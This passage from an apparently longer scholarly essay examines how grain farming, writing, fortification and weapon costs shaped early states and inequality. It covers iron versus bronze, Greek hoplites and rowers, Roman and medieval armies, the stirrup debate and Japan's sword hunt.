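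*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) provides better evidence on what came first. Related cultures may resemble each other because they share ancestors, so counting them as separate cases exaggerates the evidence. Opie and Atkinson therefore placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often societies on each branch gained or lost grain farming, taxes, writing and states. They estimated the rate of becoming a state at 0.07 for societies that relied on grain and zero for those that did not. Intensive farming, which uses methods such as irrigation and fertiliser to get more from the land, doubled the rate at which states appeared, but states took it up six times as fast as other societies did. Large harvests may therefore have been more a result of states than a cause.

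Grain was far from sufficient, though, since only about one in six grain-growing societies were states. Another 14 states relied on other foods, most of them small and in tropical Africa. Within the Atlantic–Congo language family, Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states. Their method assumes that people mostly inherit customs along with their language, but people often copy crops and institutions from their neighbours.

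### Protection, canals and the difficulty of leaving

Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors. In a formal model by Mayshar and colleagues, a selfish ruler drives off the bandits and commits to a fixed tax. Farmers are better off under him than with no ruler, because they can plant more grain without fear of losing it all. The ruler can survive only if the tax pays for keeping the bandits away, which requires cereals to be much more productive than tubers.

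In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring argue that people accepted the first governments because they needed public works. Their evidence comes from southern Iraq, where the rivers sometimes changed course. When a river moved away, households that had watered their fields directly from it needed canals, which they could not easily build alone. States formed in these areas, and people built canals and began to pay tribute. If states arose mainly to extract wealth, a river's departure should have made them less likely, because dry land gave a ruler less to take.

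This is stronger evidence than a comparison between distant societies, because it follows the same places before and after an unplanned change. But it does not show that the bargain stayed fair, since whoever controls a canal can threaten to cut off the water. It also does not rule out a role for cereals, the region's staple crops. Mayshar and colleagues themselves accept that grain could have led to hierarchy through cooperation. Villagers in the Jordan Valley built a communal storage pit around 9000 BC, and somebody probably had to supervise it and share out the food.

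Another rival explanation is that states formed where people could not easily leave. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that defeated villagers in the Amazon could move elsewhere and live much as before, while mountains, desert and sea blocked escape in Peru. David Schönholzer and Pieter François tested this idea in *The Origins of States* by comparing each area's fertility with that of its surroundings. They found that states were much more likely to form in fertile places surrounded by poor land, such as the Nile valley. Mayshar and colleagues reply that people in the Amazon grew tubers while those in the western valleys of the Andes relied mostly on maize, so Carneiro's example fits their theory too. The two explanations are compatible, because grain is easy to tax only while the farmers who grow it stay.

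### Rulers who could not measure the harvest

A ruler who doesn't know what a district produces may tax it too little, or so heavily that he ruins it. Its residents know more than he does. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argue that this gave rulers a reason to govern with councils, whose consent they sought before making policy. They think this practice arose independently in a large fraction of human societies. It was democratic in a limited sense, since a council might represent only a few leading families.

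A ruler could instead send officials to measure the land. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) presents bureaucrats and councils as alternatives. His examples of measurement include Chinese land maps and Aztec symbols for soil types. A Cato Institute review quotes his argument that writing, geometry and accounting "reduced the information advantage that members of society had over rulers". In western Europe, the state bureaucracy disappeared with the Roman Empire, while early democracy survived at the local level. Later kings who wanted money or support had to call assemblies of nobles, bishops and townsmen, who had power of their own.

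The oldest case is Mesopotamia, where people in the city of Uruk invented writing in about 3300 BC. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) compares 32 political communities in Mesopotamia and western Iran between 3500 and 2900 BC. Those that adopted writing built more and larger government buildings, and were more likely to have several layers of officials. Writing seems to have helped governments administer people, but Benati and colleagues found no effect on military strength.

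The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because governments with more to administer had more reason to write things down. Writing also spread mainly to communities run by religious elites, so the larger buildings may partly reflect how temples were organised. Worldwide, Opie and Atkinson found that writing usually followed taxation. They found writing in 40 per cent of the societies that collected taxes and 9 per cent of those that did not, but tax data were available for only 83 societies.

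The evidence that writing undermined councils is weaker. Benati and colleagues cite a worldwide comparison by Stasavage (2021), in which societies with writing were as likely to have councils as those without it. This may be because a council can use written accounts to check on a ruler. Writing was not essential to large states either, since the Incas ruled an empire without it.

### Walls around the village and walls inside it

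Rulers and rich families also had to defend what they had collected. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, by the archaeologist Mark McCoy and seven colleagues, uses house sizes to compare inequality at fortified and unfortified settlements. In Southwest Asia, fortified villages appeared at about the time farming began. For the next four thousand years, their houses were about as equal in size as those in unfortified settlements, or slightly more so.

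The earliest of these villages had a single wall around the whole settlement. McCoy and colleagues suggest that people who depended on their neighbours for defence avoided displays of wealth. But they found no period or region in which fortified places were significantly more equal, so this is only weak evidence that war reduced inequality. *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur, 2026) formally models a related mechanism. When societies compete for land, an elite may share more of its income with workers so that the population grows and can hold its territory. How much it shares depends on how useful extra people are in war.

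Between about 4300 and 2100 BC, fortified settlements in Southwest Asia became more unequal than unfortified ones. Where government was less collective, the Gini was 0.406 at fortified sites and 0.299 at unfortified ones. The layout of the walls also changed. At Mersin-Yumuktepe in Anatolia, a fortified citadel stood in the middle of an undefended lower town. After this transition, every fortified site with inner walls had a Gini above 0.55.

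McCoy and colleagues believe that inner walls protected the richest families from their own neighbours as well as from invaders. If so, fortification, which had once made the rich depend on everyone else, now made a revolt less dangerous to them. This is plausible, but the database does not record whether the large houses stood inside the inner walls, which might also have protected a temple or a shared grain store. In Southwest Asia, 81 per cent of the sites in the quarter with the largest houses had fortifications, compared with 10 per cent of those in the quarter with the smallest, but this may simply be because rich places were more worth attacking.

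In southeastern North America, a similar rise in inequality did not last. It began around AD 1000, when people founded Cahokia, a large centre in what is now Illinois. The Gini there peaked at 0.498, and the inhabitants built enormous wooden palisades from about 1150. By 1250, fortified settlements in the region were again no more unequal than others. Drought, floods and fighting probably contributed to the decline, and people eventually abandoned a vast area. McCoy and colleagues point out that farming there was labour-limited, so people who left could find land elsewhere. In Southwest Asia, where the rise lasted, farming was becoming land-limited. With only two regions to compare, this explanation remains a guess.

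### Why some large states were less unequal

Some cities whose rulers had grain, officials and walls did not become very unequal. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used the same house database to measure how closely inequality followed the size and complexity of states. The number of levels in a political hierarchy accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in inequality between sites. The most unequal sites were in complex states, but so were many fairly equal sites.

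The researchers then added a measure of how far power was concentrated, based on each government's finances, leadership and architecture. At sites with at least 50 measured houses, hierarchy alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation, and the two together accounted for 42 per cent. Of 29 leading cities with collective governments in states with three or more levels, only Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan, both in Mexico, were more unequal than expected for an autocratic city at the same level.

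Feinman and colleagues conclude that growth made greater inequality possible, while institutions affected how much of it people experienced. They think a government's source of income mattered. Rulers could monopolise metals, herds and trade routes without needing many workers, but a government that depended on its people's labour had to attract them and persuade them to stay. In the data, collectively governed states with larger populations tended to have more unequal leading cities, but autocratic states showed almost no such relationship.

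The measures of government and inequality are not fully independent, because a palace makes house sizes more unequal and may also lead an archaeologist to classify the government as autocratic. Classification is difficult in other ways too. Feinman and colleagues list Cahokia among the collectively governed cities with low inequality, whereas McCoy and colleagues associate the rise in inequality around Cahokia with less collective government. Wealth may also have helped some families take over governments that had been collective.

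There are few examples of how inequality changed after states collapsed, and they differ. House sizes became more equal in England after Roman rule ended, but more unequal in central Mexico after the decline of Teotihuacan, a city with a collective government. This difference is consistent with the idea that Teotihuacan's institutions had restrained the rich until the city declined.

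## Bronze, iron and the citizen soldiers of Greece and Rome

The first states grew up in the Bronze Age, when good metal weapons were expensive. Iron later made them cheaper. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in 1936 that cheap iron broke the privileges of the warrior aristocracy. The citizen armies of Greece and Rome are the best-known cases of ordinary men fighting in the main line of battle. But iron could have spread without reducing inequality, and citizens could have gained rights for other reasons.

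### Scarce tin and common iron

Bronze is copper with about 10 per cent tin, which makes it harder and easier to cast. Tin is much scarcer than copper. In the second millennium BC, the only deposits large enough to supply the Mediterranean lay in western and central Europe and in Central Asia. Williams, Montesanto and colleagues (2025), in *From Land’s End to the Levant*, used lead isotopes to estimate the age of the ore behind tin ingots from ships that sank off Israel in about 1400–1300 BC. The ore was about 290 million years old, which matches the deposits in Cornwall and Devon but is too young for those on the German–Czech border. A smith in the eastern Mediterranean could therefore depend on tin from the far end of Europe, and anyone who controlled a port on the way could influence who got it.

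Iron's main military advantage over bronze was probably that more people could have it. Iron makes up about 5 per cent of the earth's crust, roughly a thousand times as much as copper, and many regions have ore that early smiths could use. It was still expensive at first. In the early second millennium BC, merchants in Anatolia valued it at up to forty times its weight in silver, and it came into wide use across the Near East only between about 1200 and 600 BC. Early iron was not clearly better than bronze. To make a much harder blade, a smith had to add carbon and cool the hot metal quickly, and few early pieces show that smiths did this consistently.

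Many archaeologists now think that iron spread because of the political upheaval at the end of the Bronze Age. Archaeologists once thought that smiths turned to iron because the tin trade had collapsed, but bronze from Greece, Cyprus and the southern Levant shows no fall in tin content at that time. The political explanation complicates the argument about weapons, because the fall of the palaces could have both spread iron and reduced inequality.

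### Did inequality fall when iron arrived?

If cheap arms make a society more equal, as Andreski's theory implies, inequality should have fallen where iron came into use but not where bronze did. In June 2026 Castañeda Garza, an economist at Uppsala University, published the most direct test. He used the global database of house sizes and focused on ancient Eurasia, where both metals were indigenous.

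He first compares each locality only with itself, so permanent features such as good pasture can't explain any difference, and he holds constant how easily rulers could take the harvest. Iron is associated with a Gini coefficient about 0.07 to 0.10 lower, and bronze makes no difference. He finds a similar effect in an event study, which lines places up by the date a change reached them and tracks what happened before and after. In his third comparison, which covers several technologies, only iron reduces inequality, while bronze, ploughs and animal traction, cavalry and writing have no clear effect.

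A fall of 0.07 to 0.10 is substantial. If the richest tenth of households all lived in large houses of the same size, and everyone else in small houses of the same size, the richest tenth's share of all floor space would drop by 7 to 10 percentage points. The fall is also about half to two-thirds of the gap Bogaard and colleagues found between labour-limited and land-limited sites.

Castañeda Garza calls the findings exploratory, and they come mostly from the Iron Age Mediterranean and Britain. Much else changed in these regions while people were adopting iron. In the Mediterranean, Greeks built planned towns such as Olynthos. Kohler and colleagues attribute a late fall in European inequality partly to that town and to Halieis, where the Gini was only 0.10. Britain is an awkward case for the theory because it had plenty of tin. Williams and colleagues recount that people there dug tin ore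 out of stream beds and switched entirely to bronze by about 2100 BC, some six centuries before the Aegean. If bronze stayed in the hands of the rich because tin was scarce, iron should have made less difference in Britain than elsewhere.

The dates are another source of error. According to *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025), the database records when metalworking first appeared in a region, so a village may count as using iron before anyone there owned any. Castañeda Garza found that plausible errors in the dates did not overturn his results.

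Earlier work on the same houses mostly had similar results. Kohler and colleagues found lower inequality with iron in the world as a whole, in Asia and in Europe. But among places that had farmed for less than 1,500 years, inequality was higher with iron. That group includes Great Zimbabwe, the capital of a southern African kingdom, which lies outside the region where Castañeda Garza found his effect. So cheap metal does not seem to have had the same effect everywhere.

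His result for ploughs agrees with that of Kerig and colleagues. It need not contradict Bowles and Fochesato, because land might not have become scarce until centuries after the first ox teams arrived, and an estimate of ploughing's average effect could miss such a delayed change.

The results for writing and cavalry concern wealth, and political power may have changed even if the distribution of wealth did not. For instance, the larger government buildings that went with writing in Mesopotamia did not necessarily make private houses less equal. In a study of horses and states, Kumagai finds that cavalry fostered autocratic government.

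### Weapons, tools or smaller houses

Even if iron did reduce inequality, weapons may not have been the reason. Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026), in *Kuznets at -7000*, consider two explanations. The first, from the historian Axel Kristinsson, is that iron made it possible to arm large numbers of men for the first time. A nobility is too small to supply so many soldiers, so ordinary men gained bargaining power. The second is that metal changed how wealthy people stored their wealth. A farmer rich in grain or cattle needs a large house to keep them in, but metal fits in a chest, so house sizes could become more equal even if fortunes did not.

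Some evidence supports the second explanation. Copper smelting also went with slightly lower inequality, although copper did not give everyone weapons. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* reports strong evidence of differences in wealth at Great Zimbabwe, but a Gini of only 0.256 for houses. On the other hand, Castañeda Garza found no such effect for bronze, which was valuable and easy to store. Houses in Britain also became larger on average as well as more equal between the Late Bronze Age and the Late Iron Age, which is hard to explain if people no longer needed the space. Where researchers can check house sizes against documents, the two sometimes agree closely. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions give a wealth Gini of 0.51, and the houses give 0.54.

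A third possible explanation for the lower inequality, given by Washington State University, is that poorer people had better access to tools and resources. A family with an iron sickle and mattock could get more from its own plot, whether or not anyone in it owned a spear. This explanation is hard to separate from the weapons account using Castañeda Garza's result, because iron made both tools and weapons cheaper at about the same time. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what share of men carried arms in each place, and house plans don't record that.

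Kings could also use cheap iron to equip larger armies. Childe himself later linked iron to the rise of empires. ASOR, a scholarly society for the archaeology of the Near East, describes how inequality grew in the region's cities during the first millennium BC, even as iron spread under the rule of large empires. It suggests that inequality grew because empires made it easier to move people, goods and capital across long distances, much as free-trade agreements do today.

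### From metals to governments

*Warfare* (Boix, 2015) looks directly at political institutions, whereas house sizes cannot show who ruled. Boix points out that centralised government appeared only around 3000 BC, about five thousand years after people domesticated plants and animals, and he attributes the delay to primitive weapons. In his theory, the kind of government then depended on whether weapons favoured looters or the people they robbed. According to a review in La Vie des idées, Boix thinks that technology shapes the political order, which determines inequality. On that view, a fall in wealth inequality after iron arrived should result from a change in who governed.

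Boix divides military technology into weapons and the organisation of armies. He accepts that they affect each other, since an army with horses will tend to develop cavalry, but he tests them separately. For weapons, he focuses on materials and examines what happened to political institutions after new materials arrived. This helps because a metal's arrival is easier to date than a change in tactics. It is also less likely to be a result of local political institutions, since politics does not determine where ore is found but can affect tactics, as when a city fights in close formation because its citizens already trust one another.

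Athens, Sparta and Rome all had iron but had very different governments, so iron can't explain the differences between them. To explain those, we have to look at who served in the military and on what terms.

### How rich were the hoplites?

Hoplites, the heavy infantry of the Greek cities, carried a large round shield and a thrusting spear and fought side by side in a formation called the phalanx. In the traditional account, farmers of middling wealth bought their own equipment, became essential to their city's defence and won political rights from the aristocrats. The classicist Victor Davis Hanson gave a well-known version in *The Other Greeks* (1995), describing "broad-based" governments of independent farmers. Iron explains only part of this story, because a hoplite's spearhead was usually iron but his helmet and much of his armour were bronze.

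Historians disagree about when the phalanx formed. On the traditional view, it appeared by about the seventh century BC, early enough to have helped bring down aristocratic governments. Others think Greeks fought in looser groups for much longer and adopted the close formation gradually, perhaps not until the fifth century. In ACOUP's *Hoplite Wars* (2026), the historian Bret Devereaux takes a middle position, arguing that hoplites formed a shield wall with fairly regular spacing from an early date but doubting that the two sides pushed against each other in a mass. If the later date is right, the phalanx came too late to explain the first political reforms, though men could have bargained over military service whatever formation they fought in.

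The dispute about wealth matters more for the weapons argument. In 1886 the German historian Karl Julius Beloch assumed that about half of free households belonged to the hoplite class. Hanson estimated that hoplites made up 20 per cent of adult residents in Boeotia, a region north-west of Athens. Half of those adults were women and some of the men were too old to fight, so his figure works out at over 40 per cent of free households, not far below Beloch's.

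The historian Hans van Wees challenged this picture using the property classes of Athens, which ancient writers credited to the sixth-century reformer Solon. The zeugitai, traditionally identified as the hoplite class, needed a yearly income from land or other sources worth at least 200 medimnoi of grain (about 10,400 litres), roughly three to six times what a peasant household needed to survive. Van Wees calculated that producing this much grain took a farm of about 7.5 hectares, large enough for the owner to live off rents or slave labour and do little work himself. Athens did not have enough land for many farms of this size. He estimated that the zeugitai made up between 5.6 and 25 per cent of citizens. The range is wide because both the number of citizens and the property threshold are uncertain.

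Athens put far more hoplites in the field than the zeugitai and the two richer classes could supply. Van Wees concluded that most of the others were better-off thetes, members of the lowest class who had farms of around three hectares. They fought in the same line as richer men but without the same political privileges. Devereaux suggests that many Greek cities had a similar structure, in which the richest 10 to 20 per cent of free citizens formed the legal hoplite class, another 20 per cent or so fought as hoplites without its full rights, and the remaining 60 to 70 per cent were too poor to fight as hoplites. He calls such a city a "landlord's republic". Only the class systems of Athens and Sparta are known in any detail, so the general pattern is a reasonable guess.

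His estimate also changes the likely population of Greece, because historians work it out partly from the size of armies:

| | Beloch | Devereaux |
|---|---|---|
| Hoplites | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of free men who fought as hoplites | 50% | 40% |
| Free men | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| All free people | 3,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Enslaved people | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Total population | 4,000,000 | 6,500,000 |
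| Hoplites as a share of the total | 12.5% | 7.7% |

The last row is a rough military participation ratio that leaves out rowers and light troops. Some of the change comes from Beloch's method of counting children, which Devereaux thinks underestimated the free population. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen used a different method, based on the number and size of Greek towns, and reached a total of 4 to 6 million, which gives the higher figure some support.

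If van Wees is right, fighting as a hoplite did not by itself bring political equality. Poorer hoplites gained full rights only with the Athenian democracy, which also admitted many men who had never fought as hoplites. Oligarchs who tried to undo such reforms usually wanted to limit political rights to a few thousand of the richest households, which would have excluded many hoplites. This fits Aristotle's link between heavy infantry and oligarchy better than it fits Quigley's chronology.

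### The men who rowed the fleet

Athenians too poor to buy weapons and armour could still row a warship. The trireme, a warship of the fifth century BC, needed about 170 oarsmen, so poor citizens who had been of little military use became essential to a city that depended on its navy. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that the naval crowd strengthened the democracy because it had won the battle of Salamis against Persia in 480 BC, the victory on which Athenian power at sea rested.

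The trireme was an expensive weapon, and no poor man could have bought one to use against the government. The rowers had influence because the city needed to recruit thousands of them. Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons would not predict this, because it is based only on what a weapon costs, not on how many people it takes to operate.

In 508 BC, about 25 years before it built its large fleet, Athens adopted the reforms that historians usually treat as the start of its democracy. Rowing therefore cannot explain how the democracy began, but it may help explain why poor citizens gained more influence in the decades after Salamis. Democracies also arose in cities that were more rural than Athens, where rowers are less likely to have been decisive. Devereaux thinks the main change in such places was that small farmers, a large group in any Greek city, gained full political rights.

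### The same equipment in Sparta

Sparta had hoplites too, but its full citizens, the Spartiates, did not farm. They lived on the harvests of the helots, a subjugated population who were forced to work the land and greatly outnumbered them. The Spartiates thought of themselves as equals and had a say in government, but they ruled over the helots as a hereditary class.

The perioikoi, who lived in their own communities around Sparta, are an even better test of the weapons argument. They fought as hoplites in the same army as the Spartiates, with the same kind of equipment, but had no part in Spartan politics. They were armed and needed, so on either version of the argument they should have had influence. They may have lacked it because they lived apart from the Spartiates, mostly on poorer land, and would have had to organise across many separate towns.

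Cheap weapons do not help people whose masters can stop them from owning any. Iron was no scarcer in Sparta than elsewhere, but the Spartiates could keep the helots unarmed. When Sparta needed helots as soldiers in 424 BC, it sent 700 of them north to fight as hoplites under the general Brasidas, and it later freed the survivors. Military service could therefore bring concessions even in Sparta, but the Spartiates decided how many helots could serve, and the great majority remained in bondage.

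### Rome's larger army

Rome recruited much further down the social scale. Under the Republic, about 90 per cent of free households were probably liable for taxes and military service, and most of the infantry wore some armour. In 212 BC Rome had 185,000 men under arms. The largest army the Greek cities ever assembled, at Plataea in 479 BC, had about 80,000, although mainland Greece may have had more people than Roman Italy.

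Devereaux attributes the difference to Roman policy rather than cheaper metal. For about a century the state founded colonies on conquered land, which increased the number of farmers who could afford to serve. It also taxed citizens in proportion to their wealth but paid every infantryman the same wage, so money moved from richer soldiers to poorer ones. Rome combined wide military service with greater equality within the infantry, as Andreski would expect, but here the state redistributed land and money in order to raise a large army.

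Despite the greater equality among the infantry, Roman aristocrats were probably richer than Greek ones even before Rome's great conquests, and some could call on hundreds of dependants. Citizens elected the highest officials in an assembly that gave more weight to the votes of the rich. Rome had a much higher rate of military service than Athens but a less democratic government, which is hard to explain if the share of men under arms determines who rules.

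Roman conquest also reversed the trend in Britain. Houses there had been getting more equal in size during the Iron Age, but according to Kohler and colleagues, both average house size and inequality rose sharply under Roman rule. Both sides had iron, but the Romans also had an empire that could tax the province and connect its richest families to distant markets.

### Citizens and slaves

Slavery made some of this citizen equality possible. Greek writers often assume that a hoplite on campaign has an enslaved servant to carry his equipment, and the richer hoplites could leave their farms because slaves or tenants worked them. Beloch estimated that a quarter of the population of Greece was unfree, and more recent estimates run as high as half, but the evidence is not good enough to settle the figure.

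Slaves could fight when they could get weapons. In 73 BC a group of gladiators led by Spartacus escaped from a training school in southern Italy, armed tens of thousands of followers and defeated several Roman armies before losing in 71 BC. But Rome had many free citizens to send against them, and the revolt did not end slavery. A large citizen army could protect its members from an aristocracy and still keep other people enslaved.

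Cheaper arms probably helped to widen the ruling group in parts of the ancient Mediterranean from a few noble families to thousands of citizens. Women, slaves and conquered peoples remained excluded, and the labour and land taken from them helped to pay for the citizens' military service.

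## Mounted warriors and hereditary military classes

Rome could field large numbers of armoured infantry because the state paid them and helped more farmers afford equipment. In the kingdoms that replaced the western empire, rulers had less money, and a warrior usually needed land or a rich lord to equip him. The cost of equipment helps explain why mounted warriors so often became a hereditary ruling class. But it is only part of the explanation, because Japan's rulers closed their warrior class to outsiders after cheap firearms had spread, and Egypt had expensive cavalry without a hereditary nobility.

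### What a horseman cost

The law code of the Ripuarian Franks, who lived along the Rhine, lists the value of goods that a killer could hand over as compensation. Coupland (1990), in *Carolingian Arms and Armor in the Ninth Century*, gives its prices for weapons and armour, and ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, January 10, 2025* (2025) gives prices for animals:

| Item | Price in solidi |
|---|---|
| Coat of mail | 12 |
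| Warhorse | 12 |
| Sword with scabbard | 7 |
| Helmet | 6 |
| Leg armour | 6 |
| Shield and lance | 2 |
| Cow, for comparison | 3 |

The full set with a horse came to 45 solidi, or 15 cows. Versions of the law give different values for livestock, and one that values a horse at 7 solidi and an ox at 2 would put the total at about 20 oxen. Few men owned everything on the list. Charlemagne required body armour only from royal vassals who held at least twelve mansi (a mansus was roughly one peasant family's farm). Even Count Eccard of Mâcon, a rich man, left only one coat of mail in his will.

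An English archer on campaign in the early fourteenth century earned 2 pence a day, so a good longbow cost him nine days' pay. A metal helmet and a padded jacket alone cost £1, or 120 days' pay. ACOUP points out that an archer could not simply save up for better equipment, because food and other living expenses took nearly all his wages. Even if he bought a horse, he needed somewhere to keep it between wars.

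Feeding the horse was a large expense in itself. Bachrach (1988), in *Caballus et Caballarius in Medieval Warfare*, estimates that a 1,300-pound warhorse ate about two tonnes of grain a year. When farmers harvested only two grains for each one they sowed, feeding one horse took the surplus of about nine farm workers. By the thirteenth century they harvested about three, and the surplus of two workers was enough. The number fell so sharply because seed and the farmers' own food came out of the harvest first, so a modest improvement in yields greatly increased the surplus. These rough estimates suggest why a horseman needed an estate with people working on it.

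Training also favoured families with land. The ninth-century abbot Rabanus Maurus quoted a proverb that a horseman can be made in youth but hardly ever later. Recruits practised jumping on and off wooden horses from either side with a drawn sword. Groups of riders also had to learn to turn together at speed, and each horse had to be ridden for at least two hours every day. A farmer's son who was needed in the fields could not spend his youth this way, but a landowner could give his son time to train and later leave him the armour and the estate.

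Townsmen sometimes owned expensive equipment too. In 1304 the heavy infantry in the militia of Bruges, a rich trading town in Flanders, had armour and weapons worth an average of £21 a man in local money, about two-thirds of a skilled artisan's yearly wages. Two years earlier, at Courtrai, Flemish infantry had defeated an army of French knights. Bachrach lists many other battles in which disciplined infantry beat cavalry, and many in which the horsemen chose to dismount and fight on foot.

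### The stirrup debate

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White traced the power of the mounted nobility to the stirrup. Stirrups may have originated in China as early as the fourth century, according to the University of Oxford's *9. Stirrups*, and invaders from Central Asia had brought them to Europe by the early seventh. White thought that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks, recognised their military value in the 730s. Stirrups allowed a rider to hold a lance firmly under his arm and drive it into the enemy with the weight and speed of his horse, a technique called mounted shock combat. To get enough men who could fight this way, Charles granted them land in return for service. White believed that these grants gave rise to feudalism, by which he meant a hierarchy in which lords gave land to vassals who owed them loyalty and military service.

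Before White, the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner had linked feudalism to a sudden Frankish need for cavalry, which he attributed to the war against Muslim invaders from Spain. According to Sloan's *The Stirrup Controversy* (1994), White accepted most of this theory but replaced the war with the stirrup as the cause.

In *Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough* (1963), Peter Sawyer replied to White's claims about the stirrup and Rodney Hilton to his similar claims about the plough. Sawyer objected that the stirrup made new methods of fighting "possible, not inevitable", so it could not by itself explain why a society changed. Walton's *Stirrup Thesis* (2022) points out that White said in his book that a new device "merely opens a door", but elsewhere wrote as if the results had been inevitable. The Anglo-Saxons illustrate the difference between possible and inevitable,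 since they knew about stirrups but still fought on foot against the Normans at Hastings in 1066.

White's dates were also wrong. In 1970 the historians Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach separately published detailed evidence against his account. The Franks fought on foot at the battle of Tours in 732, Charles Martel's most famous victory, and did not widely adopt stirrups until later. Coupland notes that Carolingian pictures show horsemen throwing or stabbing with their spears. No picture of a lance held under the arm survives from before the eleventh century, about three hundred years after White's supposed revolution.

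Experiments have also weakened the claim that shock combat depended on stirrups. In *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Hemming describes how Peter Connolly reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tested one on her own horse. It held her securely enough to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In a 2016 trial, Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell found that stirrups increased the force of a lance blow by less than 30 per cent, whereas fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled its energy. If a stronger lance blow could transform society, these later improvements should have changed it more than the stirrup did.

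Specialists no longer accept White's argument, although Hemming found a version of it in a university textbook published in 2021. They still disagree about how feudal institutions began, and many doubt that "feudalism" is a useful name for arrangements that varied so much. Sloan adds that other societies had armoured cavalry, both with and without stirrups, but no feudalism. The historian Stephen Morillo argues instead that cavalry rose because early medieval governments were too weak to recruit and drill good infantry, which left landowners and their followers as the best-trained fighters available.

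Morillo argues that weak government came before the dominance of the horseman. White may still have been right that rulers paid for cavalry with land, because a king with little cash had few other ways to support a man who needed a warhorse. But if so, the main cause was the price of the whole outfit combined with the weakness of the state, and the stirrup was a minor part of that price.

### A model of warriors and producers

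*The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) models how the expense of raising warriors affects their number and wealth. The model has two hereditary classes. Producers grow the food, and warriors own the land and take a fixed share of the crop. People in both classes have more children when their incomes rise, but a warrior's child costs more because it needs training and equipment. Each class therefore grows or shrinks until its members earn just enough to replace themselves.

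Suppose that output is 100 and the warriors take 30. Let the cost of a warrior or a producer be the income at which he has just enough surviving children to replace himself. If a warrior costs 3 and a producer costs 1, then:

warriors = 30 / 3 = 10

producers = 70 / 1 = 70

If there were 15 warriors, each would receive only 2 units, and they would raise too few children to maintain their numbers, so the class would shrink to 10. If better armour then raises the cost of a warrior to 6, the same 30 units support only 5 warriors, while there are still 70 producers who earn 1 each. The military participation ratio, which Rowthorn and colleagues calculate as warriors divided by producers, falls from 14.3 per cent to 7.1 per cent, and a warrior's income rises from three times a producer's to six times. Andreski described this pattern.

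Taking a larger share of the crop makes the warrior class larger but, in the long run, makes no individual warrior richer. If each warrior still requires 3 units but the class takes 40, there will eventually be about 13 warriors and 60 producers, with the same incomes as in the first example. Producers would not gain permanently from a revolution either, because their numbers would grow until their incomes fell back to 1. These results depend on population adjusting fully, which could take generations, and producers who lost part of their harvest could go hungry in the meantime.

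Fixing output at 100 is a simplification. In the full model, output depends on the number of producers and the amount of land, and a society with a stronger army holds more land. Halving the number of warriors could therefore reduce output, unless the new weapons made up for the smaller number of men.

Rowthorn and colleagues support the model with cases from Andreski. In Poland, military service became a privilege of the nobility as heavily armed horsemen took over the main fighting, and peasants became serfs. In Persia, according to Andreski, the free foot soldiers disappeared after the Sassanid dynasty introduced stirrups and heavy armour in the third century AD. That date is doubtful because it is earlier than the first good evidence of stirrups in China. Armour and large horses were expensive even without stirrups, however. Andreski collected these cases to illustrate his theory, so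 they are a weak test of it.

The model also does not explain how the two classes arose. Nobody in it can move between them, whereas in medieval Europe the younger sons of nobles often sank into a lower class. Its producers never fight, although commoners on foot served in most medieval armies. It has no towns like Bruges that can arm their own citizens, and no ruler who can pay for a warrior's training or forbid other people to own weapons, as rulers did in Egypt and Japan.

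### How Japan's rulers closed the warrior class

Under the model, a weapon that is cheap and easy to use should increase the number of fighters and reduce their advantage over everyone else. Sixteenth-century Japan seemed to be moving in that direction. Rival lords had been at war since the late fifteenth century, and in 1543 Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns. Japanese smiths soon learned to make them in large numbers. A lord could train a farmer to use a gun in much less time than he needed to train a samurai, a member of the warrior class, to use a bow on horseback. Armies came to rely on *ashigaru*, foot soldiers who often came from farming families and carried guns, spears or bows. At Nagashino in 1575, gunners behind wooden fences helped the lord Oda Nobunaga defeat the Takeda family, who were famous for their cavalry. Historians doubt the traditional story that 3,000 gunners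 fired in rotating volleys.

Villagers also fought for themselves. In the province of Kaga, Buddhist leagues of farmers, priests and minor warriors overthrew the military governor in 1488 and largely ran the province until 1580. They won power half a century before guns reached Japan, so their victory depended on organisation and older weapons. The leagues are an exception to Andreski's claim, repeated by Rowthorn and colleagues, that no peasant rebellion in Japan ever succeeded.

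Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who disarmed the villages, had himself risen through the ranks of these armies. He was by tradition the son of a farmer who had served as a foot soldier, and he became one of Nobunaga's generals and then the most powerful man in Japan. In 1588 he ordered officials to confiscate farmers' swords, spears, bows and guns, a campaign known as the sword hunt. He promised to use the metal for nails and bolts in a hall for a great statue of the Buddha. His more practical reason, also given in the edict, was that weapons in the villages made taxes harder to collect and encouraged uprisings.

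Hideyoshi then made it harder for people to change their occupation. In 1591 he forbade warriors' followers to become farmers or townsmen, and forbade farmers to leave their fields for trade or paid work. His officials surveyed the land and recorded who farmed each field and how much rice it should yield. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, made this division last. They and the regional lords kept most samurai in castle towns and paid them in rice, so these samurai no longer had villages of their own to lead in revolt.

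In this caste-like order, birth largely determined who could govern and who could wear the samurai's pair of swords, though some commoners gained samurai status through adoption, purchase or reward. Samurai and their families made up perhaps 6 per cent of the population. The order gave power to many men who were not rich. Many samurai lived on small stipends, while much richer merchants had no claim to high office.

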